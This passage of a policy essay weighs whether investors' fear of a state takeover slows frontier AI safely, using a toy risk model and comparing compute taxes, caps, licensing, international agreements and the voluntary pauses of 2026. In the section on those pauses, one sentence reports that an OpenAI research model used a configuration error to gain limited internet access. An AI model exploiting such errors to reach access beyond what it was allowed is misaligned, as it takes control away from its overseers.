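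If safety spending falls by 25%, each unit of capability work gets 0.75/0.8, or about 94%, of the safety spending it had before. Risk per unit then rises by 6.7%, and home risk falls to 0.8 × 1.067 = 85.3% of its initial level. The work that moves adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 9% of that initial level, so total risk falls by about 5.7%. If safety spending falls by 30%, total risk rises by about 0.4%.

The next table keeps the 20% fall in capability work and shows how far safety spending can fall before total risk starts to rise.

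| Leakage (L) | Risk of moved work relative to home (ρ) | Fall in safety spending that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | 36% |
| 30% | 1.5 | 30% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 50% | 2 | 20% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 15% |

If Lρ is more than 1, leakage is above the earlier break-even level for a careless rival, and fear of takeover is harmful even if the ratio of safety spending to capability spending stays the same. In the bottom row, for example, a 20% fall in both kinds of spending raises total risk by 5%.

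For small changes, the benefit disappears when safety spending falls about 2 − Lρ times as fast as capability spending. With no leakage, safety spending can fall almost twice as fast before that happens, because cutting capability work both reduces the amount of dangerous work and leaves less for the remaining safety money to cover.

A developer tied to long computing contracts could easily exceed that limit. In the last section's example, such a developer cut safety spending by 25% but capability spending by only about 4%. With the same L and ρ, its total risk would rise by about 24%. A scare could therefore raise risk in its first year but lower it by the third, once contracts had expired and managers could cut data centres too, although leakage would probably grow over the same period.

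The results depend heavily on the assumed link between safety spending and risk. If doubling safety spending per unit reduced risk per unit by 29% instead of 50%, a 30% cut in safety spending would lower total risk by 5.5% instead of raising it by 0.4%.

### What the illustration leaves out

The formula counts every unit of capability work as equally dangerous. If AI becomes dangerous only above some threshold of capability, cutting work far below that threshold mainly delays when developers reach it. The formula also doesn't account for timing, so a month of delay has the same value whether dangerous systems are one year away or ten. It also leaves out overhang, the possibility that computing power and other inputs build up during a delay and make later progress faster.

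It also leaves out AI's benefits. If capability work at home falls by 20% and 30% of the lost work reappears elsewhere, the net loss is 14% of the original work. Suppose AI's benefits are proportional to the amount of work. Giving up 14% of the benefits to avoid 5.7% of the harm is then worthwhile only if the expected harm is at least 2.5 times the expected benefits.

### How deliberate brakes compare

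If capability work fell by the same 20% but safety spending didn't fall, total risk would drop by 27% instead of 5.7%. A government or company that slowed AI on purpose could try to protect safety work. A government might tax compute, require licences, cap the size of training runs or agree with other countries to slow down. Companies can also pause on their own, as two did in 2026.

| Brake | Targets dangerous work? | Spares safety work? | Easy to adjust or reverse? | Limits displacement? |
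|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of takeover | Poorly | No | No | No |
| Compute tax | Roughly | Only with credits | Yes | Only if other countries join |
| Licensing | Yes, if the tests are good | Yes | Yes | At home, but not abroad |
| Compute cap | Roughly | Mostly | Yes, but with a risk of overhang | At home, but not abroad |
| International slowdown | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Slowly | Yes, if the main countries join |
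| Voluntary pause | If the company chooses well | Yes | Very | No |

### Taxing or capping compute

A compute tax charges developers for the computing power they use. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes taxes as flexible because lawmakers can change the rate, phase it in, exempt small companies and give credits for activities they want to encourage. Congress can also pass a tax by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while many other laws need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster.

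A tax could also pay for oversight. One percent of Anthropic's $70 billion in commitments for a single year would be about $700 million. Congress gave CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models, at most $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year.

The right tax rate is hard to find because it depends on the expected harm from frontier AI, and Faivre and Cen consider estimates of that harm inherently speculative. A rich developer might pay the tax and carry on. If the tax covered only rented computing, large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. They might also avoid any national tax by training models abroad.

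Improvements in algorithms would gradually weaken a compute tax. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the tokens (pieces of text) that models produce, gives the example of a company that learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computation. Its compute tax halves, although its AI replaces just as much human work. A token tax would avoid this problem, but it would do less to slow the development of frontier AI because it would leave most of the training of new models untaxed.

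A compute cap forbids training runs above a certain size. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating models' capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Officials can assess the size of a planned run in advance, and few companies can afford the largest runs.

Better algorithms weaken a cap too. If they tripled training efficiency each year, as in the earlier overhang example, the time horizon of the best model allowed under a fixed cap would grow by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Officials could lower the cap to compensate, but they would have to know how fast secret algorithms were improving. A cap on single training runs also doesn't limit the compute developers use for experiments.

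Some AI executives prefer limits on capability. Amodei would let an agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans AI may become. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Such limits would target danger more directly than a compute cap, but only if someone could measure that danger reliably.

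### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a developer needs official approval before it trains or releases a powerful model. *Certified Safe* (2024) outlines a version based on US aircraft certification. Before training, the developer describes the model, predicts its capabilities and shows how it will protect the model from theft. During training, the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets a list of safety requirements. It can release the model only after the regulator has checked the results.

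Of the brakes considered here, licensing could best separate dangerous work from safe work. A regulator could stop one model, let another continue, and exempt safety research. For example, Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would not apply to safety work.

Licensing depends on tests that nobody has yet developed. *Certified Safe* lists five main challenges, including writing a complete set of safety requirements, designing reliable experiments for each, and stopping developers from using an unapproved model internally. Regulators may also need more time than lawmakers first give them. A 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after a drug disaster. Amodei's proposal allows for this by letting an agency extend the wait.

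Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of complying and small ones can't. Amodei's rules would cover only frontier companies, which answers part of this objection, but a company trying to reach the frontier would eventually have to pay those costs too.

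### Slowing down together

Only an international slowdown deals directly with work that moves abroad. Belfield proposes an international agency to check each country's AI rules, and an agreement that only countries that comply may import the most advanced chips. A country that tried to attract developers with lax rules would lose access to the advanced chips those developers need. This could work because many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear equipment under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

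Such an agreement could take years or decades to build, and a country that makes its own chips would have less reason to join. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on keeping humans in control of AI, with the support of Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, but getting inspectors into data centres would take much more than that.

Even companies in the same country may have trouble coordinating. On 12 September, the heads of the four largest US developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to companies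 slowing down individually.

Officials have been sceptical about exempting AI companies from competition law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Under existing guidance, companies are fairly safe from antitrust liability if they share technical information about cyber threats, but the guidance doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development. A law requiring every developer to slow down would make a private agreement unnecessary.

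### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused in response to a specific danger and resumed once it thought it had dealt with that danger.

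On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. The delay wasn't a response to an incident. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company will delay further if its safety and security still aren't good enough in January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety-related work, mainly from the teams that train and run models, and more than 100 others are following. Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it won't use a new frontier model for capability research on its successor until 14 days after training ends.

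Anthropic is moving people from capability work to safety work, which is almost the opposite of what we would expect fear of takeover to do. Suppose a developer cut capability spending by 5% and raised safety spending by 20%. With the same leakage as before, risk in the illustration would fall by 23%. That is about four times the benefit of the takeover scare, with a quarter of the slowdown.

But a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company wants, and rivals can use the time to catch up. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) points out that Anthropic is also still doing smaller-scale research, which makes up for some of the delay. If Lifland is right that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, the staff transfers may matter more than the delay.

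Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its good practices. When new recruits chose the company because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and he says those employers then often take more interest in it. thezvi likes this but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, and writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

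The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, doesn't do that. The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the controls, hire outside auditors and give a board committee oversight of the results. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it names no common auditor or single way to test models.

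CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments don't require any company to slow down, but they could still raise safety spending. The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can influence what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If courts came to treat the accord's controls as part of reasonable care, a company that skipped them would be easier to sue for negligence.

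### The case for an accidental brake

In theory, most of these brakes are better than fear of takeover, but they may never exist. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law to slow frontier AI. Investors who fear losing money can act without waiting for Congress, a treaty or a reliable test of dangerous capabilities, and they don't break competition law if they decide separately not to buy shares.

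Companies may also find the threat of a takeover harder to weaken than a tax. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions that would leave a tax with little effect. Companies can lobby against a takeover too, but investors may stay nervous as long as prominent politicians keep talking about one.

Nobody can count on investors' fear of a state takeover to slow AI development when it's needed. Anthropic's record share sale suggests that in 2026 there was too little of this fear to slow the leading developers much. A threat strong enough to frighten investors would probably need serious support in Congress, and a Congress close to seizing AI companies could presumably pass a compute tax instead.

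Fear of takeover could also make better brakes less likely. A company that expects officials to use its test results as grounds for seizing it has a reason to keep evaluators out. In the illustration, the fear reduces risk by 5.7%, while a law that spared safety spending would reduce it by 27%. Ignoring any overlap between the two, the fear does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of such a law by more than about 21 percentage points. The fear could also make better brakes more likely, if companies supported licensing hoping to avoid a takeover.

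### Takeover terms that protect safety spending

A government could promise to repay a company's recent safety and security spending in full if it took the company over, whatever it paid for everything else. That could keep some of the slowing effect while reducing the harm.

The research programme in the last section costs 100 and would return 150 in five years. The owners have a 44% chance of keeping the company that long, so they value the programme at about 67 and don't fund it. If the state promises to repay the 100 on takeover, the 56% chance of repayment adds 56 to its value, for a total of about 122, so they fund it. A capability project with the same cost, return and wait, but not covered by the promise, would still be worth only 67, and the owners would reject it.

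A promise of repayment would do less for a company that had run out of cash, since the money would come only after a takeover. A bank might lend against the promise, but only if it trusted a government that was threatening to seize the company. A tax credit for safety spending would help sooner.

The state could also pay more for companies that passed an independent safety audit. Suppose a company is worth 100, the chance of takeover is 50%, and the state would pay 70% of the company's value if it passed and 10% if it failed. The company is then worth 85 to its owners if it passes and 55 if it fails, so they would spend up to 30 on passing. Investors would also have a reason to prefer careful developers, which should make capability work less likely to move to careless ones. But generous compensation would weaken the brake on the companies that passed.

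Officials could reduce the harm further by applying the same terms to every frontier developer and promising not to seize a company for refusing a military contract. Otherwise, a developer could do everything right on safety and still lose its business over an unrelated dispute.

### Checking what counts as safety

If the state repaid only safety and security spending, companies would want to classify as much of their spending as possible that way. Suppose a developer spends 96 on capability and 4 on safety. By relabelling a twentieth of its capability spending, it could more than double its reported safety spending. The state would then repay some of the capability spending it wanted to discourage.

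Faivre and Cen expect similar relabelling if governments tax companies only on their AI activities. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* identifies a related problem with subsidies: a developer can use the same compute for safety or performance. Even an auditor who knew what a company did with its chips might not know how to classify work that served both purposes.

The state could judge companies by results instead of spending. Belfield mentions the research organization RAND's five levels of security, which range from basic protection to resisting the most capable states. Auditors could test whether a company had reached the level it promised. Tests of model behaviour are easier to game, because developers can train a model to pass them without making it much safer in other situations.

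Auditors can check spending most easily when the money leaves the company, as with grants to universities or fees for outside evaluators. Internal alignment research is much harder to check. If the state repaid only spending that auditors could confidently verify, it would cover the cost of locked server rooms and release tests but leave out much of the long-range research that fear of takeover is most likely to discourage.
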